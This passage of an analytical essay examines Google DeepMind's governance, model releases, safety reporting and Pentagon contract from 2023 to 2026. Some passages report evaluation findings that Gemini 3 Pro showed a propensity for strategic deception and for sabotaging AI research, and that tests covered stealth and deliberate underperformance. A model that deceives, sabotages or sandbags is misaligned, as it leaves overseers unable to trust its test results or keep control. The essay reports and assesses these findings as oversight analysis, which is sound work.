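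The app team did not yet belong to Google DeepMind, so it is hard to blame the merged lab for this. If Google's structure contributed at all, the more likely fault was the distance between the people who trained the models and those who turned them into a product. Pichai promised to shorten that distance in both of that year's reorganisations, though neither memo mentions the images. Google kept a popular feature off the market for about six months while competitors offered theirs, which suggests it still cared about quality despite its rush. But its release process fell short of careful, because it tested too little before the launch and then reacted strongly to a public embarrassment.

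### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free. The company called it its most capable model and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google published no model card, although it had promised governments to report the abilities, limits and risks of such models (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

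Google gave two explanations for the missing model card. A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". The next day Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no card because the company considered the release "experimental". The dates come from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. PauseAI is a party to the dispute, but its timeline links to the public record, and Fortune's reporting matches it on the main events.

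The six-page card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said that a fuller technical report would follow with the final version, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). It planned to publish a complete safety report only "once per model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager". He pointed out that it left out key results, such as those from red teaming, and suggested that Google might not have finished its safety tests or might have adopted a policy of holding the results until every user had the model. He also worried that Google would stop reporting separately on versions adapted for purposes like coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the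 original.

On 28 April Google added a mention of outside testers to the card without naming them. A longer report followed in June.

In August, 60 British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter published by PauseAI. They asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name each model's outside testers and state exactly when they tested it. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments. It said that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and other outside groups tested its models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

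The accusation covers two promises, and the evidence is much better for the second, on which the lawmakers had a good case. Google had promised in Seoul to assess a model's risks before deploying it. It says that it did, and nobody has shown otherwise. Bankston inferred from the missing results that the tests were unfinished, and even PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of this promise. Google had also promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risk. Fortune asked in April whether the British or American institutes had tested the model, and Google did not answer. In its August reply to the lawmakers, Google named AISI but did not say whether the institute had tested the model before 25 March or only afterwards.

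Google's defence rests largely on having called the release "experimental". This has some merit, since companies need to try out unfinished models, and a preview can reveal faults that internal tests miss. But Google made this model free to everyone and called it its best. The White House pledge covered major public releases more powerful than any existing model, with no stated exception for previews. If a company can postpone its duties by labelling a model experimental, the pledge has no fixed starting date. The request for a definition of deployment was therefore the most useful part of the lawmakers' letter.

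### Gemini 3 Pro and its safety report

Google documented its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, far better. It released the model in November 2025 and published a model card and a separate report under its safety framework the same month. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promises more essential information than earlier cards gave. It also states that specialist teams from outside the development group attacked the model by hand, but it doesn't state whom those teams reported to.

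Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any Critical Capability Level, though it had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it. Testers set the model 12 hard tasks, such as writing a program to exploit a known weakness. They allowed at least 10 attempts at each and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, against 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. In two cases it found a shortcut the testers had not intended, but they counted those because they thought it could probably have solved the tasks properly. The model completed none of 13 newer challenges that simulate an attack from start to finish. These preliminary results were the main reason for placing it below the critical level, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

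The finding on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is harder to interpret because Google changed its framework between assessments. An earlier system, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, crossed the alert threshold. Google at first could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level, though further analysis put it below. Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the alert threshold, even though it scored better on some biology questions. The revised framework weighs the extra harm a model might cause in the real world, whereas the earlier one focused mainly on ability. The new approach may well be the better measure, since answering questions about a virus is much easier than producing one. But because the measure changed, the two results do not show that risk fell. Google kept its safeguards against this kind of misuse in place as a precaution.

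The report also includes findings that a company might have preferred to leave out. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. They also found it better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently succeed at complicated sabotage. Google's experts accepted that users might encounter deceptive behaviour in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was bad at hiding its actions and understanding its own situation. The model passed one of four stealth tests and three of eleven situational awareness tests.

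The results for each type of risk are attributed to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot tell who found what, although the lawmakers had asked for names and dates. The evaluators also tested an earlier version of the model, which Google judged materially the same as the one it released. Labs often make this compromise to get outside results before launch, but it leaves the company to decide whether the differences between versions matter.

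Public criticism and the law probably both encouraged Google to publish more. The European Union's duties for companies that make general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and Google's report refers to its "systemic risk assessment", a term from the AI Act. Google had been making voluntary promises about reporting for more than two years by then, but it published the fuller report when regulators were about to gain the power to demand one.

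### Limits on publishing research

DeepMind had built its reputation on published science. In 2022 it produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures Smith reported from the start-up Zeta Alpha. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had made publishing harder, with stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

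Some of the scientists also said that the lab had held back work that showed Google's models in a poor light or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Most companies would embargo a new training method to protect a commercial lead, but suppressing an unflattering result is worse because outsiders need such results to judge whether a model is safe to use. Some of the unnamed sources had left the lab and may have been frustrated authors, though seven sources is a good number for a story of this kind.

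Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, said it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. That seems too pessimistic. AlphaFold made DeepMind famous and gave chatbot makers nothing to copy, so Google would lose little by publishing the next such system. Competitors could gain most from work on language models, and the rules are likely to restrict its publication.

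Google's secrecy about its research began to grow before the merger. In February 2023, two months before the labs combined, Jeff Dean told Google's researchers to hold off sharing their work, according to a Washington Post report quoted on Slashdot (2023). DeepMind's researchers had complained about layers of approval years earlier. The transformer, which Google's researchers published in 2017, had become the basis of ChatGPT, and this gave executives enough reason to be more secretive even without a merger.

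### Whether Hassabis resisted commercial plans

Some scientists thought DeepMind had become too commercial, but other people complained that its leader, Hassabis, was not commercial enough. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had worked against some efforts that could have brought Alphabet revenue or a better position in AI. Four unnamed people said he turned down an offer from OpenAI around 2019 to work together on advanced AI. Others said he gave little priority to a DeepMind project on financial trading, which began in talks with the asset manager BlackRock and later faded.

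Hassabis's allies at Google rejected the idea that he neglected the business. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told Reuters that he cared about the long term but was delivering in the short term too. The examples are also weaker than they appear. Two people described OpenAI's offer as a pact under which either lab would tell the other if it came close to AGI, and the two would then collaborate, so declining it was hardly a refusal to make money. Both episodes also seem to date from when Hassabis was running a separate lab and trying to keep it separate.

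By 2025 Hassabis was responsible for products, and the merger had changed what Pichai and the founders would judge him on, though his view of what AI is for may not have changed. He said he wanted to restore the "shipping culture" Google had 10 to 15 years earlier and to take "calculated risks", according to Lichtenberg. That September the lab's image editor, Nano Banana, brought 13 million first-time users to the Gemini app in four days.

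### How much the merger explains

Google was in a much stronger position at the end of 2025 than in early 2023. Gemini had improved so much that OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). The article also quotes Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, who was surprised that "Google plus Demis counterpunched so effectively". Alphabet's shares rose by about 65% in 2025.

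The merger probably contributed to this. Pooling chips and ending duplicate work would help any company short of both compute and senior researchers, and moving the app into the lab gave the researchers faster feedback. The size of the merger's effect is hard to judge because, in the same years, Alphabet was raising its capital spending steeply, the founders had come back, and the whole company had become willing to release products it would once have kept internal. Two separate labs with the same added money and urgency would also have improved. The share price is even weaker evidence of the merger's effect, since it also reflects Search, Cloud and the outcome of Google's court cases.

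Some of the weaker safety practice blamed on the merger began before it. Google rushed out Bard, lowered its bar for fairness and told researchers to share less while Brain and DeepMind were still separate. OpenAI, which has no parent company and had no such merger, published the safety document for its Deep Research system weeks late and issued none for GPT-4.1. Meta's model card for Llama 4 came out in the same month as Google's and was about as short. All three companies faced competition at the same time, and this explains their behaviour better than anything peculiar to Google DeepMind.

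Google DeepMind released a model without a model card in March 2025 and another with a detailed safety report in November. Its structure changed little in those eight months, so the merger does not explain the difference.

The merger may have made lapses more likely by concentrating responsibility in one manager. From October 2024, Hassabis was responsible for the model, the app that carried it to the public, and the lab's own researchers on responsible AI. Five months later, the lab released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. If anyone in the lab had wanted to delay the release until the card was ready, the decision would have fallen to Hassabis, who also had the most to gain from launching. No one has reported such a dispute, so this weakness in the lab's structure cannot be taken as the explanation for the missing card. Hassabis kept all three responsibilities until August 2026, when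 he became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Pichai announced in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

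## The 2026 overhaul of Google DeepMind

By the summer of 2026 Hassabis's deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had been in charge of developing Gemini for more than a year, according to five unnamed sources in a Reuters investigation that Calcalist published as *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini*. On 5 August Google put Kavukcuoglu in charge of the whole lab, but did not give him Hassabis's title of chief executive. A month later it moved about 90 people who assess the risks of AI models out of the lab and into the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Two much stronger models followed in the autumn, but the timing alone does not show that the new structure was responsible.

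### Kavukcuoglu, Brin and the running of Gemini

Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis's deputy, joined DeepMind in 2012. In June 2025 he took a second post as Google's chief AI architect, which made him a senior vice-president reporting directly to Pichai, Hassabis's boss, according to Albergotti (2025) in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*. He also moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

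Two of Reuters' sources said that Hassabis had already stepped back, delegating the management of Gemini shortly after helping to launch it in 2023. Another said that Kavukcuoglu was the lab's main contact with Google Cloud even before he left London. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) reports that one engineer had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google replied that he was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View. One engineer's observation is weak evidence of how a chief executive works, though it fits the accounts of delegation.

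Sergey Brin influenced Gemini without holding an executive post. In April 2026, as Anthropic previewed a powerful model called Claude Mythos, he told hundreds of employees at a meeting that the lab had to move faster, one person told Reuters. At an event for AI researchers in June, he said of Kavukcuoglu, "I poke and prod him and the team," and admitted that this could be disruptive, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. He added that Kavukcuoglu was the one who organised the groups and got them to deliver.

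The rest of Brin's role is less certain. One source told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu had his backing. A source also said that Brin had pushed resources towards particular areas, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems could improve their own abilities with little human help. Google declined to answer questions about his involvement. Few project leaders would treat a founder's request as mere advice, so his interest probably affected how the lab used its people and chips.

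### The missed dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro at its annual conference in May 2026 and promised to ship it the next month. It missed that deadline and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model in August. Nolan counts three missed deadlines in all. In the meantime, Google released three smaller models, called Flash. The best of them ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs, according to Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis. Gemini 3 had been ahead of all its competitors the previous November.

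Two people told Reuters that Google had delayed its flagship by two months because internal tests showed it trailing competitors in coding and other areas. Google told Fortune only that the model was in testing, but acknowledged that it needed to improve at coding and at agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. On this account, the delay was commercial. Google had rushed out Bard in 2023 because it had no chatbot on the market, but by 2026 it had a popular app and little to gain from releasing a flagship that lost to its rivals on every coding test.

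The lab was also losing senior people. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who had returned to Google and co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic. David Silver, one of DeepMind's best-known researchers, had left earlier in the year to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

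Employees told Nolan that people had left because rivals offered a great deal of money, some of it in shares of companies about to go public, and because they were frustrated at being behind. A few resigned over Google's April contract with the Pentagon. An engineer who had long worked 60-hour weeks, the amount Brin recommended in 2025, said constant crunch time burns people out. Google said people move between technology companies all the time. Another engineer said Google had paid some staff large retention bonuses, but Alphabet shares could not offer the same prospect of sudden wealth as shares in a company that had yet to list.

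### The dispute over chips

Pichai told analysts in July that Google would build more infrastructure to ease the shortage of TPUs, which affected the lab, consumer products and Google Cloud. Calcalist, citing Reuters' sources, reports that Gemini had numerous project leaders who disagreed with one another. Two sources said that these disagreements and limited computing capacity left some areas that later proved critical, including coding, short of resources. Four sources also blamed bureaucracy for making Google slower than its rivals to release models. Google declined to comment on either claim.

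As an illustration, suppose Google has 100 units of compute. Cloud takes 50, in line with Ashkenazi's estimate, Google's own products take 30, and the lab divides the remaining 20 equally among five project leaders. If coding needs 8 units to keep up with competitors, it is 4 short, and each of the other four leaders would have to give up a quarter of their share to make up the difference. Any of them could reasonably object that their own project would suffer. Taking the 4 units from Cloud would reduce its share by only 8%, but Cloud has promised those chips to paying customers. Coding stays at 4 units unless someone can overrule all of these people.

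Hassabis had defended the 2023 merger by arguing that Google lacked the compute for two frontier projects. Pooling the chips stopped two labs from competing for them, but the leaders of the one very large project then continued to compete for them.

However, in a shortage someone still has to choose which work goes short. One of the engineers who spoke to Nolan traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat while competitors moved ahead on coding. By the time the lab noticed, months had passed, and "then it also becomes political". Three engineers blamed the delays on the failure to give coding priority. This seems a better explanation than scarcity alone, and it makes the parent company partly responsible. Search is Alphabet's main business, and a lab under pressure to defend it had good reason to put its best efforts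 into chat. Reuters and Fortune may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears.

Google Cloud executives expected Kavukcuoglu's promotion to ease their tensions with the lab over TPUs, one source told Reuters. He had a reputation for caring about commercial results, and they already knew him. They may have hoped for quicker decisions or for more chips. If they hoped for more chips, the lab's researchers would have less reason to welcome his promotion.

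### The changes of 5 August

Pichai and Hassabis announced the changes in memos to staff, which Google published. Kavukcuoglu became senior vice-president of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai and responsible for Gemini, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve developers. Hassabis, now the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, would stay in London, continue to run Isomorphic, work with Pichai on AGI strategy and advise the lab's leaders. A Google spokesperson later told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say over major decisions at DeepMind.

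Jeff Dean left the company the same day. He and Sanjay Ghemawat, another of Google's most senior engineers, were starting a public benefit corporation, which can weigh a social purpose against profit. Google was a founding investor. Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's technical work with Dean, also left. Google said these departures were unrelated to Hassabis's move, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Alphabet's shares fell 4% that day.

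With Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals gone, Kavukcuoglu was the only co-leader of Gemini still at Google, so the departures did as much as the memos to concentrate authority in one person. Three sources told Reuters that teams under the departing leaders had been unusually free to work on things other than Gemini, and that Google had not yet told those teams what would happen to their projects.

Google presented the change as something Hassabis wanted. He wrote that he had decided to hand over daily operations to concentrate on "the big picture", and Pichai wrote that they had long discussed such a role. Hassabis had been busy with other work. In July he proposed an American-led body through which the AI industry would regulate itself, according to 赵 in *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*. In the same article, Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, comments that the announcement only confirmed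 how the lab already worked.

Others saw the overhaul as a response to failure. One of Nolan's engineers said that Google usually responds to serious underperformance with a huge reorganisation and a new division of compute. Pichai did not mention the delays, but wrote that the lab was "super focused on the areas where we need to improve". Kavukcuoglu told staff they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

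These explanations are compatible, since Hassabis may have wanted to stop managing while Pichai wanted a faster lab. But Hassabis's wishes explain only why he left the job, not why Pichai gave his successor a lower title. A chief executive can claim to speak for an organisation with its own identity, while a senior vice-president runs one of several parts of Google. Some DeepMind employees read the change this way, according to Axios.

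### London and California

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was shifting from London to Mountain View. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the lab's leadership would remain in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research under Kavukcuoglu.

Google's reply is probably accurate about where people work, but the engineers were talking about where decisions are made. Google could keep a large, well-funded London office and still decide Gemini's future elsewhere. The executive with the final say works in California, as does his boss. Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important coding project, had also moved there from Britain, according to The Straits Times. There was a decent argument for the shift. People familiar with the lab told Bloomberg that running it from two continents had complicated decisions and frustrated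 staff on both.

At a lab-wide meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told employees that their daily work would stay much the same. They also said that several non-technical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure, according to two of Reuters' sources.

### The transfer of the responsibility team

Later in August, Google told about 90 members of DeepMind's responsibility team that they would move to global affairs. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal broke the story after seeing an internal email, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The fullest summary of the Journal's report is *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* by Blueprint for Free Speech, which campaigns for whistleblowers. DIGITIMES dated the move to early September.

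The team tested whether models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also studied how chatbots affect users, including their psychological health. If Google counted this team as non-technical, the label fit poorly, because testing a model for weapons risks requires a good understanding of both the model and the weapons.

Members of the team objected that the move would compromise the independence of their research and make it harder to detect threats. They expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, and so to struggle to work out which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company denied that its safety work would suffer, saying that many teams across Google work on safety and responsibility and that bringing them closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform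 safety for our models and products".

The objection about access is convincing, and Pichai made the same argument when he moved responsible-AI researchers into the lab in 2024. Google hasn't explained why being close to other responsibility teams now matters more than being close to the developers.

Google's case for the team's independence is stronger than its statement suggests. Within DeepMind, the team would have worked under Kavukcuoglu, who is responsible for shipping Gemini and its app. In global affairs, it can raise objections to a launch with Pichai without first going through Kavukcuoglu, which removes a weakness that the lab had under Hassabis.

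But global affairs also defends Google before legislators, who have asked hard questions about chatbots and their users. A study that finds psychological harm would be awkward for the division, so the team's research on users may be at more risk than its weapons tests. Nobody has reported that Google suppressed such a study.

The change may also be smaller than it sounds. Tom Lue, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, oversaw legal work, public policy and frontier safety governance, according to his Stanford biography, *Tom Lue*. If the 90 people worked under him, they already shared a manager with lawyers and policy staff, and the difference would be that their old manager belonged to the lab.

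Google's refusal to let people stay is harder to explain. It may have wanted to keep experienced testers away from the developers, but a simpler explanation is that a team may not survive a transfer if its members can opt out. Either way, the refusals meant that the lab lost people who knew its models and wanted to keep working alongside the researchers who built them.

Little has emerged about the team's work since September, but this is only weak evidence that the move went well, because Google's staff are not free to speak. In November, DeepMind employees in London objected to legally binding secrecy terms (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Researchers at the lab wanted permission to discuss the risks of AI in public, as The A.V. Club also reported in *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

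### Who accepts the risk of a new model

Google's written rules for dangerous AI abilities predate the overhaul. Version 3.1 of its safety framework, published on 17 April 2026, mainly added a set of lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The other covers a model's stealth and awareness of its own situation. A model reaches this second threshold when Google can no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model might significantly undermine human control.

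A model that has reached one of these lower thresholds can go to outside users only after the same unnamed "governance function" that judges models at the critical levels accepts the remaining risk. Google mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating disputes, but it does not mention a body that makes the decision.

The omission has mattered more since August. Accepting the risk of a frontier model is surely a major decision, and Google says Kavukcuoglu has the final say over major decisions at DeepMind. If he has the final say over this one, the executive who most needs a launch can also approve its risks. But the decision might instead belong to the Launch Review forum or the committee of senior executives above it, in which case his promotion may have changed little.

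The framework also gives Google considerable discretion when it releases models in quick succession. After Google assesses a new frontier model, a later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google treats two systems as versions of one model when their basic abilities come mainly from the same large training run. Because Google releases something almost every month, it will have to make this judgment often. The people who know how each version differs from the last are best placed to make it, and they work in the lab, which is one reason to take the transferred team's worry about access seriously.

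The levels for AI that speeds up AI research involve the same dependence. Google may judge these partly from its own progress in making research faster. This is sensible, since no outsider is likely to try harder to speed up Google's research than Google does, but that evidence comes from developers who also want the research to go faster. If Brin has indeed steered resources towards recursive self-improvement, the lab is working towards an ability that its own framework treats as a potential source of severe risk.

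### Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, the first model of the new family, on 30 September, eight weeks after the change of leadership. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) promoted the model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Cybersecurity defenders received it first (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*), and developers got access in October. The second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, followed on 28 October. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) stressed its skill at cybersecurity and long tasks.

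Carbon put Google back in first place on Artificial Analysis's index with 59 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). The model was much better than Argon at coding, but it trailed several competitors on professional tasks and made up answers more often than Argon on a test of factual knowledge.

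At first only selected defenders could use Carbon, through Google's Fairwind Program, probably because the model is skilled at attacking software. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) lists results from Google's own evaluations, in which the model, with its safeguards off, scored 54.8% on ExploitGym and 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, both security benchmarks. Early access gives defenders time to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers have the same tool. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release. It promised wider access "as soon as possible", once it had gathered feedback and improved the safeguards.

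The restriction lasted 13 days. On 10 November Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026) also described the earlier release as limited to cybersecurity companies. Thirteen days is long enough to fix faults that experienced testers find quickly, but short for defenders to repair much software, especially in large organisations, where installing a single update can take weeks. The release was still more careful than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had opened to everyone at once.

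Google also documented Argon far better than it had Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 13 October, Dragan and Popa (2026) described the company's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. According to TrustList, Argon launched two weeks before Carbon, so this explanation came out at about the same time as the wider release rather than weeks later.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) appeared the same month. It has about ten pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks alone, in which Google assesses the model separately against the critical level and the new tracked level. It also covers tests by independent outsiders and the possibility that a model detects a test and deliberately does badly, which matters because a low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could.

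There is less public evidence about Carbon's safety than about Argon's. The security scores and Google's participation in government testing show that the company examined the model's most obvious danger. But they provide little evidence about biological weapons or stealth, where an improvement over Argon could matter just as much. Argon's long report therefore does not prove that Google assesses every Gemini 4 model equally thoroughly, and the framework does not require this.

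### Work that began before the overhaul

Gemini 4 was in training before Kavukcuoglu took over the lab. Hassabis wrote on 5 August of great progress with new models "including Gemini 4", and Nolan reported that Google had said the training was under way. The dates also support this. A 90-day training run, like the one in the earlier invented example, would have finished on 3 November if Google had started it on 5 August. That is almost five weeks after Google announced Argon and six days after it announced Carbon.

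Google had also chosen its fast pace of releases before the overhaul. In July, Pichai told investors to expect a new model almost every month. The lab had already recognised its problem with coding, and Brin had spent months telling key employees that Google had to catch up.

The overhaul could have affected the later stages of development. Eight weeks is long enough to move chips to post-training, stop a competing project or settle an argument about which version to release. Reuters' sources had blamed disagreements over such decisions for Google's trouble with coding, so giving one person the final say may well have helped. But Kavukcuoglu had already been responsible for developing Gemini for more than a year, so if he deserves credit for Carbon, he also deserves some of the blame for Gemini 3.5 Pro. His supporters could plausibly answer that he lacked full authority until August, but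 that is hard to reconcile with the claim that his promotion only confirmed how the lab already worked.

The new structure had even less to do with the restricted releases. Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos in the spring, and the US government was asking companies to let it test strong models before release. Any frontier lab with a model this good at breaking into software would have faced the same pressures, whoever ran it.

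Argon's safety report also does not show that moving the responsibility team did no harm. Google published it only about six weeks after the move, so staff must have designed many of the tests, and probably run some of them, while the team was still in the lab. Google had already published a detailed report for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when Hassabis was chief executive. If the testers have lost access to the developers, they may not think of some questions they should ask, and the harm is more likely to appear in models that Google began training after September.

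## Google's Pentagon contract and DeepMind's limits on military use

On 27 April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Google's launch reviewers decide whether a model is fit to release, but the parent company's contracts determine what customers may do with it afterwards. Google signed the agreement even though DeepMind's founders had tried to limit military use when they sold the lab in 2014, and several of its leaders had promised in 2018 not to support autonomous weapons.

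### From a ban to a case-by-case judgment

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly promised that nobody would use the lab's technology for weapons or other military purposes. Neither company published the terms. Even a binding promise would be hard to apply to Gemini, because staff from both DeepMind and Google Brain built it after the 2023 merger. After the founders' bid for independence failed, the lab also had no outside body to enforce the promise.

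Google made its own promise in response to a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the project and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web. Google let the contract expire in March 2019, and the data company Palantir took over the work.

In June 2018, during the revolt, Pichai published a set of AI principles that committed Google not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google would still help armed forces with cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). That summer DeepMind, Hassabis, Legg and Jeff Dean signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous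 weapons.

About 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the lab, asked Google in May 2024 to end its contracts with military organisations, according to *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*. Nine months later, Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis and James Manyika announced the change in a blog post, arguing that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. Google would now go ahead where it judged the likely benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks.

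Their argument supports working with democratic armed forces, which the 2018 principles already allowed, but it doesn't explain why Google had to drop the ban on weapons. According to Alex Turner, then a research scientist at the lab, Hassabis later told staff that the principles hadn't changed. He may have meant the values behind them, but Google had replaced a list of things it would not do with case-by-case judgments.

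### What the Pentagon may do with Gemini

The April agreement amended an existing contract worth up to $200 million, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). About three million Pentagon personnel could already use Gemini on unclassified systems. The military uses its classified networks for more sensitive work, including mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

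In parts of the contract reported by the news site The Information, the two sides state that Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons or target selection without "appropriate human oversight and control". But Google cannot veto the government's lawful operational decisions. It also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

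Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, argued that "should not", unlike "shall not", places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. He also thought Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the military from doing something lawful. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person intervenes between identifying a target and ordering fire, The Decoder reported.

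These interpretations are based on excerpts from Google's agreement. Other clauses could strengthen or weaken the limits, though only an unusual one would turn "should not" into a prohibition. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the defence secretary for the full text of the agreement and seven others, and complained that Congress had received no meaningful details (Warren, 2026).

Google would also struggle to detect a breach. Turner argues that a classified network cannot send data back to the company. Google's staff therefore could not check the model's written reasoning for signs of deception, a safeguard that Google discusses in its safety framework. Military staff could check it instead, but they would need training. Turner was partly guessing at how Google had set up the system.

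### Google's case for signing

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the agreement in a memo to staff. He argued that staying engaged with governments, including on national security, would help democracies benefit from responsible technology, according to *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. A spokesperson said Google still supported the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Four months later, Walker's division took in the team that had assessed the risks of DeepMind's models.

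There is a good democratic argument for letting the law set the limits, since voters can remove a government but not Google's management. But US law has large gaps, so a promise to stay within it rules out less than it seems to. No law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, Warren wrote. Agencies can also buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI. Legal experts described this as mass surveillance in practice, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

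Refusing could also have seriously harmed Google. When Anthropic refused similar terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products. Google sells cloud services across the federal government and was fighting federal antitrust cases, so officials had more ways to punish Google than they had to punish Anthropic.

Google was still unwilling to build some of what the Pentagon wanted. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million competition to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to Tom's Hardware. Reviewers knew what the drones were for, but under the April agreement the Pentagon can choose new uses for Gemini without describing each one to Google.

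One DeepMind researcher, who opposed the deal and spoke anonymously to Nolan, conceded that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone. He worried more that the same loose terms would later apply to much more capable systems.

### The employees' letter

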